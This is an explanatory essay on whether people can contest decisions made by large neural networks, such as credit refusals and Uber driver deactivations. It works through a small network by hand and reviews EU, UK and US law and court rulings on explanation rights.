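# Explaining and contesting the decisions of large neural networks: must explanations be built into the software?

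## How a neural network reaches a decision, and how the reasons are lost

A neural network is a computer program that turns numbers describing a case, such as a loan application or a medical scan, into an answer by passing them through many small calculations. Programmers choose the layout of those calculations. An automatic process called training adjusts the settings inside them until the network's answers on past cases are close to the right ones. Banks now use large networks to help decide who gets credit. People who receive an unfavorable answer often want to know why, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out how European law gives some of them a right to an explanation. But the calculation behind a large network's answer usually contains no statement of a reason that a person could check or dispute.

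One response is to require developers to build explanations into the software instead of producing them later with a separate tool. Whether that is necessary depends on what is lost between the input and the answer.

Suppose a woman who applies for a bank loan earns 32,000 euros a year, owes 9,000 and has made two late payments. The bank's network estimates a probability of 0.74 that she will repay. The bank lends only when this estimate is at least 0.80, so it refuses her.

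### A network small enough to work by hand

Each small calculation in a network is called a unit, or a "neuron" in much of the literature. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total. A weight is a number, set during training, that determines how strongly one part of the network influences the next. In many networks, a unit passes on zero if its total is negative, a rule called ReLU. The number a unit passes on is its activation.

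Suppose a network has only two inputs, income and debts, both in tens of thousands of euros, and two units between the inputs and the final score. It leaves out the late payments to keep the arithmetic short, and its weights are fictional. Unit A gives income a weight of 1 and debts a weight of −1. Unit B gives income 0.5 and debts 1. The score then takes A with a weight of 1 and B with a weight of −0.5. For the applicant, this gives:

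- A = 1 × 3.2 − 1 × 0.9 = 2.3
- B = 0.5 × 3.2 + 1 × 0.9 = 2.5
- score = 1 × 2.3 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.05

The standard formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability of 0.74. The activations and weights used in the calculation make up the decision path, and in this example they fit in a table.

| Route to the score | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Income through A | 3.2 × 1 × 1 | +3.20 |
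| Income through B | 3.2 × 0.5 × −0.5 | −0.80 |
| Debts through A | 0.9 × −1 × 1 | −0.90 |
| Debts through B | 0.9 × 1 × −0.5 | −0.45 |

Income adds a total of 2.40 to the score, and debts subtract 1.35. A probability of 0.80 needs a score of about 1.39, which the applicant would reach by paying off 2,300 euros of debt.

Even in a network this small, a single weight doesn't determine how an input affects the result. A second applicant earns 10,000 euros and owes 20,000. His total at unit A is −1, so A passes on zero and both routes through it contribute nothing. His income then affects the result only through unit B, where it counts against him. A raise to 15,000 euros would lower his estimated probability of repayment from 0.22 to 0.20. No sensible lender would write such a rule, and with only four routes through the network, anyone can find it by hand and object.

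### From four routes to a billion

If the network has three layers of 1,000 units, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, a route from income to the score can pass through any unit in each layer. That makes 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 routes, or one billion, from that one input. A fourth layer of the same size would make it a trillion. The ReLU blocks every route through a unit that outputs zero, but if half the units in each of the three layers do so, 125 million routes stay open.

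The computer calculates 3,000 activations layer by layer, in a fraction of a second, instead of following each route separately. This gives the right total but does not record what each route contributed. Someone could still add up the routes to get a single figure for income, as in the table above. That figure would hold only while the same units stayed open, and it would leave out whatever the network had computed between the input and the output.

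Working credit networks are much bigger. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, which the Latin American digital bank Nubank uses for credit decisions on more than 100 million people. It reads a customer's raw transaction history alongside conventional data such as credit bureau scores. The larger of its two main versions has about 330 million weights in 24 layers. Software splits the transaction history into as many as 2,048 pieces, and each layer passes on 1,024 numbers for every piece. One customer's score can therefore involve about 50 million activations, not counting the numbers used inside each layer. In June 2026 the network was live in the bank's largest credit segment in Brazil and expanding to personal loans, Mexico and Colombia, according to Nubank's *CTO details AI transformation strategy built on data* (2026). *PRAGMA*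 (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of networks from the banking company Revolut with up to a billion weights, and credit scoring is among the uses tested.

### Losing the record

A system like this loses both the record of what happened during the calculation and the meaning of what happened, and these two losses are easily confused.

The record is lost because a network normally discards its activations once later layers have used them. It doesn't need to keep them to produce the score, and storing them would be expensive. At two bytes each, 50 million activations for one customer take up about 100 megabytes. Nubank scores all its customers every day, so storing the activations for 100 million customers with full histories would take about ten petabytes a day.

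The network also gets replaced. Nubank counts 17 generations of its models for raising credit limits and ten of its models for taking on customers. Someone who complains two years after a refusal may be asking about a model that the bank has retired. The inputs can change too. Braithwaite and colleagues explain that a transaction's amount, description and status can change as it goes from pending to approved to reversed, and they found one fault in which early repayments altered the dates of past purchases. Their system presents each transaction as it stood on the day of the score to keep later information from leaking into the model, and a reviewer would need the same snapshot.

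If the bank has kept the inputs, the weights and the software, it can repair this kind of loss by running the network again and recording every activation. The new run may not match the original exactly, because computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 gets 0, but if it subtracts 10^20 from itself before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. A busy server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds.

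Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured this effect in a language model. With deliberate randomness switched off, its researchers asked a large model 1,000 times to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers matched. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in a serving system that uses this method.

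*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and type of processors can also change the output, so a careful rerun needs matching hardware too. Such differences should affect a credit score less than a page of text, where each word influences the next and a tiny difference can grow. A change in a late decimal place of a single score would matter only to an applicant almost exactly on the threshold.

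Rerunning a decision is harder when the bank rents its model from a vendor. Vendors update the models they host, so the version a firm validated may not be the one running, as Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, treats running the same request a month later as a new experiment. A firm that rents its model therefore has to store any records it will need later when the decision is made.

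### Why a complete trace is still only numbers

Even if the rerun works perfectly and the bank holds 50 million correct activations for the applicant, it still can't tell her why it refused her. The computer scientist Alan Fern described this problem in 2017 in Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*. He said an honest explanation would trace the firing of every node in the network, and the result would be "completely uninterpretable to a human". In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI start from much the same difficulty with transformers, the type of network behind both language models and nuFormer. They write that the activations and weights are "not directly comprehensible".

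A network's reasons are missing partly because nobody wrote its rules. For much of what it does, no one ever had a reason in words. In an older credit model, an analyst decides that average spending over some period is worth measuring and names the measure. Training a network skips that step. Braithwaite and colleagues found that the network nuFormer had made some of these hand-made measures redundant, and that they could remove 90% of the redundant ones with no loss of performance. The network had learned equivalent or better signals from the raw transactions, but those signals had no names.

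The signals could still be named afterwards if each unit stood for one idea, but most units don't. Neuroscientists once reported a brain cell that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston. The same cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, according to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026). Artificial units are similar, in that one idea is spread over many units and one unit takes part in many ideas. In large language models, units seem to rarely match a single clean concept, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022).

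Their explanation is superposition: a network can store more concepts than it has units, by giving each concept its own pattern of activations and letting the patterns overlap. Two units are enough to show how. Say they have to carry three facts about an applicant, and that these particular units can pass on negative numbers. The arrangement below is one that Ivanitskiy and colleagues use for three colours:

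- irregular income: (1, 0)
- a recent house move: (−0.5, 0.87)
- a pending insurance claim: (−0.5, −0.87)

If more than one fact is true, the network adds their patterns together. The first unit responds to all three facts, so a reading of −0.5 from that unit alone could mean a house move or an insurance claim.

Later layers can still tell the facts apart. To test for a fact, the network multiplies each of the two activations by the corresponding number in that fact's pattern and adds the results. For someone with an irregular income and nothing else, the three tests give 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative results into zeros, so only the result for irregular income remains. If the same person has also moved house, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the tests give 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which is weaker but still correct. If all three facts are true, the patterns cancel to (0, 0), the same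 activations as for someone for whom none of them is true.

So the scheme works as long as few concepts are present at once. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learned this scheme when trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Ivanitskiy and colleagues have since proved how many concepts can be active at once in a simplified model. If the patterns are well spaced, a network can tell apart any combination of active concepts as long as their number stays below roughly the square root of the number of units. For almost all random combinations, the limit is much higher, nearly in proportion to the number of units.

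These results come from toy models, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much carried over to real networks. Evidence from real networks has grown since, though Gao and colleagues still call superposition a "hypothesized cause" of the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. If superposition is the right account, a unit-by-unit reading would be least reliable on whatever is rare about an applicant, and her best argument may well rest on that.

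The concepts may still be recoverable. A pattern across many units can have a clear meaning when no single unit does, and researchers have methods for finding such patterns and tracing the circuits that connect them. But a rerun only restores the numbers. Somebody then has to interpret them and show that the interpretation is right.

### What the applicant wants to know

How much of this matters to the applicant depends on her goal. In the small network above, she would have got the loan if her debts had been 6,000 euros instead of 9,000, because the score would have been 1.5 and the probability 0.82. If she does owe 9,000, she can pay off 3,000 and apply again. If she paid off 3,000 last spring and the bank's file is out of date, she can demand the loan now.

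Paying off the debt is recourse, because she accepts the decision and changes her circumstances to get a different one next time. Demanding the loan is contesting, because she argues that the decision was wrong and that the bank should reverse it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, say that recourse is directed at a future decision and contesting at a past one. They also note that someone who contests a decision has to find the error herself, whereas those who build and use the model have to show that it is reliable in general.

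A decision can be wrong in more than one way. If the estimate of 0.74 is accurate, about 74 in every 100 people with the applicant's record would repay, and the bank turns all 100 away. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish a decision that misjudges the person, who would in fact have repaid, from one that misjudges what her data support, given the lender's chosen threshold. They identify three kinds of evidence that should make a lender reconsider by its own standards. The file may contain a mistake, as with the debt she has already paid. Other models with equally good support may approve her. Or there may be evidence that the model didn't use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. She can use any of these without understanding the network's individual units, but she needs to know what the bank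 had on file.

An explanation also has to match how the model reached its decision. Suppose the bank sends the applicant a letter saying it refused her because of her two late payments. She'd probably believe it, but the small network never received the late payments as an input, so they can't have affected its decision. The letter is plausible, meaning that it convinces people, but not faithful, meaning that it doesn't report what produced the output. She might spend a year making every payment on time without improving her chances. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives a more serious example, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

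In a network with four routes, anyone can check the bank's letter against the arithmetic. A large network has no readable calculation to check an explanation against, so researchers test indirectly whether the explanation is faithful. These tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open validation problem.

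### Three meanings of "built in"

People who want explanations built into software can mean different things. One is a readable model, such as the two-unit network, whose computation a person can follow. Gao and colleagues try to make transformers more readable by forcing most of the weights to zero during training, so that each unit has only a few connections to trace.

Another is a decision record, which is what the surrounding software stores about one decision, including the data, the model version, the threshold, any fixed rules and what the staff did. Ren and colleagues, who study AI agents that trade on financial markets, propose testing such a record by whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from it without relying on the agent's own account. They found no study that records everything a reviewer would need to do this.

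The remaining meaning is a review procedure through which a person obtains reasons, submits evidence and has someone reconsider the decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) argues that, besides an explanation, people need a way to contest an algorithm's decision and a process for reviewing it.

A bank can have any one of these without the others. With a readable model but no record, it could show the applicant how debts count but not which figure it used for hers. With a full record of an unreadable network, the bank could show her the 9,000 euros and, once she produced her receipt, run the corrected figure through the same network. That would settle her case without anyone interpreting an activation. The record would not help the man whose raise lowers his score, because his data are correct and the fault is in the model. Neither applicant can get the outcome changed if nobody at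 the bank has the authority to change it.

The claim under test is that people cannot effectively contest the decisions of large neural networks unless developers build the explanation in beforehand, because explanations produced afterward are not good enough. The claim has to be judged separately for each of the three meanings of "build in", partly because some have much greater drawbacks than others. A bank can add a record or a review procedure around the network it already has. A readable model may mean replacing the network, and Gao and colleagues say that their readable models are extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

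## Court rulings and enforcement cases on automated decisions

Several laws let the woman whom the bank refused ask for reasons, and most of them also let her ask for a person to review her case. The idea is older than large neural networks. In 1978 France barred its courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behavior solely on automated processing, and a 1995 EU directive extended the principle beyond the courtroom, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. The purpose was to keep a person answerable for the result. Today's laws still regulate that person's role more closely than the program's design.

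### What each law gives a person

The central provision in Europe is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it or if she explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Her right to know how the decision was made comes from Article 15(1)(h), which entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

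Lawmakers have since written similar rights into other laws, with different triggers.

| Law | Whom it covers | What triggers the duty | What the organization must explain | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 22 and 15(1)(h) | Anyone whose personal data an organization processes under EU law | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The logic involved, and the significance and likely consequences for the person | 25 May 2018 |
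| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumers who apply for credit | Any automated processing of personal data in the assessment of creditworthiness | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | 20 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision that rests on the output of a listed high-risk system | Legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, in the Act as adopted in 2024 |
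| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | People in the UK who face a significant decision | No meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | 5 February 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | California residents, including employees and job applicants | A business uses the technology to replace, or largely replace, human judgment in a significant decision | The purpose, the logic and the outcome for that person | 1 January 2027 |

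For a bank customer, the biggest difference between the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive is how much automation triggers her rights. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement. European regulators wrote in 2017 that "a token review" would not count, so the article still applies if a clerk confirms every score. If a loan officer really weighs the file, it might not apply, and the customer could then lose her claim to an explanation as well. The Consumer Credit Directive closes that gap because it only requires that automated processing was "involved", as Górski (2026), a researcher at the University of Warsaw, points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*. The customer can also ask for human intervention, put her side of the case and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

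Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation only where other EU law does not already provide one. Górski concludes that credit applicants therefore have to rely on the directive, even though Annex III of the Act lists systems that evaluate creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 86 should matter more to job applicants, because it does not require the decision to be solely automated. A hiring decision may not be solely automated if a recruiter makes the final choice after looking at an AI system's ranking.

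Article 86's start date is less clear than the table suggests. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed to postpone the Act's duties for Annex III systems to December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the proposal did not change its date. But the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in the chapter the Commission wanted to delay. A company could argue that until this rule applies, no system counts as high-risk, so no one can request an explanation under Article 86.

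Since February 2026, a looser UK law has allowed organizations to make significant automated decisions by default, except those that use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. Organizations must inform the person affected, hear her objections, provide human intervention and let her contest the result. These safeguards depend on her knowing about the decision. In September 2026 the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them. It also found that gaps in regulators' responsibilities will leave some people who suffer harm without redress.

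The United States has no general right to an explanation, but lenders have long had to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 and 2023, the federal consumer finance regulator interpreted this duty to mean that lenders could not withhold reasons because their model was too complex to explain. The regulator withdrew that guidance on 12 May 2025, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, but the statutory duty remained. The survey also lists a Colorado law that will require explanations of consequential decisions from January 2027.

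None of the provisions in the table obliges a company to use a readable model. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act comes closest, requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that the companies using them, such as banks, can interpret the output. Górski sets this design duty aside because the developer owes it to the bank, and it gives the bank's customer nothing directly. The customer can demand an explanation she can use, but the bank may choose how to produce it. The law does, however, prescribe the parts of the review procedure.

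### A score can be the decision

In the example of the refused loan, one bank runs the network, sets the threshold and sends the letter. In practice, different companies often do these things, and each can tell a customer who asks for reasons that another company is responsible. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dealt with this problem in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency.

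SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it refused to reveal which information it had used and how heavily each piece had counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. OQ complained unsuccessfully to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse and then sued. The administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

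The dispute was over what counts as a "decision". If only the lender's refusal counted, as SCHUFA argued, Article 22 would apply to the lender and not to the agency. The Wiesbaden court had observed that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Its main reason was that, on SCHUFA's reading, the customer would have to get her explanation from the lender, which generally does not know how the agency reached the score. The agency, which does know, would have had no duty to explain it to her.

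The obstacles in this case were secrecy and a division of labor in which one company had the knowledge and another had the duty to explain. Nobody argued that the calculation was beyond human understanding. The ruling settles who is responsible for a score, but only when someone relies heavily on it, so a lender that uses a score as one consideration among many may still fall outside the ruling.

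The division of labor is a bigger problem with large networks. A bank may rent the model from one company, run it on another's servers and apply business rules written by a third. Piernot and the lawyer Ana Jankov observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that the organization with the duty to explain often lacks the evidence it needs. Companies tend to log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but often leave out the model version, the thresholds and the later processing that shaped the result. SCHUFA had the information OQ wanted, but in a chain of suppliers with poor records, there may be nobody who has the information needed to explain a decision.

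### What counts as an explanation

The SCHUFA ruling left open what the responsible company has to disclose. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes how that question reached the EU Court of Justice through a dispute over a mobile phone contract worth ten euros a month. An Austrian operator declined to sign up a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing too weak. An Austrian court found, in a decision that became final, that Dun & Bradstreet had neither given her meaningful information about the logic involved nor properly explained why it could not. The administrative court in Vienna then needed to know exactly what the firm had to hand over.

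On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a company owes the person an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied", clear enough to show her what data about her it used and how. The explanation must be concise, easy to understand and about the decision made in her case. This duty applies even when the system is complicated. A company does not meet it by disclosing an algorithm or describing every step of the processing, because neither would be intelligible enough. The Court suggested that a company might tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. According to the Court's press release, the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge the automated decision".

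The table of four routes for the two-unit network in the loan example is the kind of step-by-step account that the Court considered inadequate for a customer, even though it is complete and correct. In a better letter, the bank would tell the customer which income and debts it used, that the debts lowered her score, and how far her estimate fell short of the threshold. It could also tell her how much less debt would have got her the loan. She could check the income and debts against her own papers.

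The word "actually" also requires an explanation to be faithful as well as intelligible, so the letter that blames the late payments would fail. Faithfulness is the difficult part for a large network. The bank can look up the customer's data and its own threshold, but to state the principles it must rely on somebody's interpretation of the network, and the judgment provides no test of whether that interpretation is right.

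After the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company has not explained a decision to the person who asked if it gives only general information, such as how much weight a factor carries across all cases. Górski cites earlier decisions in which an Amsterdam appeals court and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court accepted such information. It can mislead an individual, because a model may give income half the weight on average and still turn one person down because of her credit history. In the SCHUFA case, the Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, had already argued that people should receive both the general weights and the reasons for their own result.

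Rijo reports that on 28 May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that met the standard. An agency that has kept the inputs, the model version and the threshold can meet that deadline, but one that has to reconstruct them may not, whatever kind of model it uses. The ruling is therefore a strong practical reason to build a decision record, although the Court did not order anyone to do so.

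### Secret formulas in Luxembourg and Houston

Both credit agencies had reasons to keep their methods secret. A competitor could copy a published formula, and applicants could learn to game it. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court accepted that such interests deserve protection but ruled that the company may not decide how far to protect them. If a company believes that a full answer would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and determines how much the person may see. A member state may not make a general rule that trade secrets always override the right of access.

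The legal commentary *Dun & Bradstreet*, from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, nevertheless calls the ruling a "pyrrhic victory" for people who contest decisions. It objects that the Court excluded in-depth technical information and introduced a burdensome procedure for balancing interests, both of which make it harder for individuals to assess a system independently.

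How serious this is depends on the kind of error. A plain account of the data will reveal an out-of-date debt figure, but not a flaw like the one that made a raise count against the second loan applicant. Finding such a flaw requires testing the model with many different inputs or examining its weights. Górski doubts that disclosure would help, because a consumer with the source code, the weights and the training data would still not know what to do. That is probably true of a consumer acting alone, but less so of one helped by a lawyer, a union or an expert, as the Houston teachers' case showed.

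From the early 2010s the Houston school district bought performance scores for its teachers from the software company SAS. SAS estimated from students' test results how much each teacher had contributed to the students' progress, and the district used the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. SAS kept its formulas secret, even from the district. The teachers' union and several teachers sued in federal court, arguing that the district was endangering their jobs without due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment before the state takes something from a person.

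In May 2017, Judge Stephen Smith allowed this claim to go to trial in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*. The district did not check the scores itself or pay anyone else to do so. It conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores from the information available to them. The union's expert, who had seen far more of the program than any teacher could, was unable to reproduce the scores either. Errors were possible at many points, from a typing mistake in the data to a fault in the code.

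The district's handling of known errors was even more damaging. It told staff in a document that it could not recalculate one teacher's score on its own. It would have to rerun and pay for the whole district's analysis again, which might change everyone else's results. A teacher who proved a mistake in her data, the easiest kind to prove, therefore still could not get a corrected score. Smith wrote of the system's "house-of-cards fragility".

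Smith's remedy also differed from the one the Court of Justice chose eight years later. He reasoned that if a public body bases important employment decisions on a secret formula that nobody can check, a court can strike down the policy without making SAS reveal its secrets. The parties settled that October. The district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them, and it paid 237,000 dollars toward the union's legal costs.

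The scores came from a statistical model, and its complexity was at most a secondary obstacle. The teachers could not check the calculation because it was secret, and even a successful check would have been useless because there was no procedure for correcting a single score. The case still gives some support to the view that developers have to prepare for challenges in advance. By the time the teachers sued, the district had no right to see the formula and no affordable way to rerun it. The district could have insisted on both when it signed the contract, and neither would have required a model that a teacher could read.

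American courts sometimes allow secret scores. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted the use in sentencing of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, although its maker would not reveal the formula. Górski attributes the outcome to a separate rationale for the sentence. On that view, secrecy is tolerable when a judge can justify the result without the score. In Houston, a school district that dismissed a teacher over her scores had little other justification.

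### Uber's drivers

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber 824,990,000 euros over how its systems had shut drivers out of their accounts. This is the largest penalty so far for automated decisions, and the main obstacle for the drivers was that no person was involved. Only one fine under the GDPR has been larger, the 1.2 billion euros that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for unlawful data transfers. The Dutch authority was responsible because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, but the case began in France. In 2020 a French human rights organization, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator CNIL.

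Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them, as Sterling reports for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also suspended the accounts of drivers with low customer ratings or, in the Dutch regulator's view, sometimes closed them permanently. The regulator found that no human was involved in any of these decisions and that Uber had deactivated drivers without warning or adequate information. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income."

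Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also argued that few people were affected, citing the 126 drivers in Europe who lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) instead reports Uber as saying that it no longer closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. The appeal may have to settle whether it did. The authority calculated the fine from Uber's 2025 turnover, so the small number of drivers does not explain its size.

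A driver deactivated for a detour he took because of roadworks needs to know that the detour was the reason, but not how the software detected it. He also needs someone at Uber who will listen and can restore his account. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined these points in 2023, when four drivers challenged deactivations for suspected fraud. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that, for three of the four, Uber could not show that a human had meaningfully intervened. Nobody had heard the drivers, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result.

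A reviewer needs both information and authority. One who has full authority but sees only the software's verdict can do little except agree with it. Górski recalls the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an opaque risk-assessment system contributed to discrimination against families and officials followed its results because "computer said so". An explanation would have helped, and the officials needed it most because they had no further insight into the cases.

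In a related case, six Uber drivers used their right of access under the GDPR to demand information about how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. A similar case concerned Ola, an Indian competitor. In 2023 the Amsterdam court upheld drivers' claims and ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. This gave the drivers material for their claims that only the companies had held before.

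Such cases may become harder to win under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission has proposed and expects to save up to five billion euros in administrative costs by 2029. Under current law, a driver can argue that automation was not necessary for his contract because a human could have made the decision equally well. The proposal would make that argument insufficient on its own. It would also give employers wider grounds to refuse a worker's request for data if the worker wants it for something other than data protection, such as an employment dispute. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute applied the amendments to four past workplace cases. They concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position over the deactivations and that workers would have found it harder to obtain evidence.

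Rijo notes that the Commission has also tried to change how regulators read Article 22. Regulators treat the article as a prohibition, which a company can violate even if nobody complains. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, announced its negotiating position on the data protection changes in *Digital rulebook* on 21 October 2026. In mid-November the European Parliament was still discussing the package. Until lawmakers agree on a final text, the present Article 22 applies.

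None of these outcomes depended on whether a person could follow the inner workings of a large neural network. That is evidence against the claim that contesting a decision requires a readable model, but it is weaker than it looks. Most of the facts date from before lenders and employers began to use such networks widely. People also sue when they have some sign that a decision was wrong, such as a dismissal after years of good reviews, so a fault hidden inside a network may never lead to a lawsuit if the people it affects don't compare their results.

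### The charge of "regulatory fiction"

Górski thinks the law's reliance on explanation, in its current form, is a mistake. He argues that researchers developed the usual explanation methods to help model builders improve their models, while a consumer needs information she can use to protect her interests. Lenders tend to give her either too little (a notice that an AI system was involved) or too much (formulas and weights unconnected to her situation). In both cases the lender complies with the law on paper but she is no better off, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

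His evidence comes partly from lawyers. In one of his earlier studies, researchers showed lawyers passages of text in which a method had marked the words that mattered most to a model's classification. The lawyers, who were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, were unsure what to make of the markings. Tax lawyers in a later study found such explanations completely unlike anything they normally worked with. An ordinary borrower is unlikely to understand them any better than the lawyers did.

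Górski's alternative is justification, which he compares to what a judge provides. A judgment has to present facts and legal grounds that support the outcome, whatever first inclined the judge toward it. Nobody expects her to report which of her neurons fired. Philosophers of science make the same distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and how she defends it. Górski also compares a credit score to expert testimony. A Polish court may follow an expert, but it cannot justify its judgment merely by saying that an expert has decided. He argues that a bank should likewise set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connect them in an argument that the customer and a supervisor can examine.

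The Court of Justice agrees with this in part, since it also rejects bare formulas and ties the explanation to the person's ability to challenge the result. They differ on whether a justification must describe what the system did. If the bank added references to its contract terms and the law, even the letter about late payments could pass as a justification without telling the applicant why this application was refused. Górski suggests that a language model could draft such justifications from the case data and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. That would make persuasive letters easier to produce, which is an advantage only if they are also true.

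The comparison with judges offers the best reply to Górski. A judge can keep her private motives to herself because her judgment can be overturned if her written reasons do not hold up on appeal. The reasons in a bank's refusal letter have similar standing only if a reviewer can examine them and reverse the refusal when they are bad. So justification can replace an account of the computation only where a reviewer has the power to overturn the decision. Even then, the review will miss some faults. If a model marks people down because of a proxy for their ethnic origin, a bank can often find a respectable justification for each individual refusal, and somebody has to examine the model to find the pattern. Górski himself accepts that technical explanations can reveal discrimination, for example by age, and that a rejected applicant could use this in court.

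On this view the technical explanation is evidence, which a person has to put into a usable form. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) shows how that might work. A legal expert sorted the AI Act's requirements by whom they address and what the explanation has to cover, such as one output or the whole system. The team then translated the requirements into technical properties: how faithful an explanation is, how stable it remains under small changes and how complex it may be. They noted whether each requirement made a property mandatory, desirable or left it unspecified, and ranked explanation methods on that basis. They did not address how a company should present the result to people, because the law seldom prescribes that and customs differ between sectors. Górski's complaint is mainly about presentation, so a company could follow both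 approaches.

A systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most research that tries to connect law with explanation methods fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles. This does not show that a connection is impossible. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, an earlier paper by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), derived requirements from several fields of European and German law, including data protection, the duties of people who manage others' affairs, and product safety and liability. It found that each field needs explanations with different properties and that current methods fully satisfy none of them. The methods were weakest on correctness and on estimates of how confident a user can be in the explanation.

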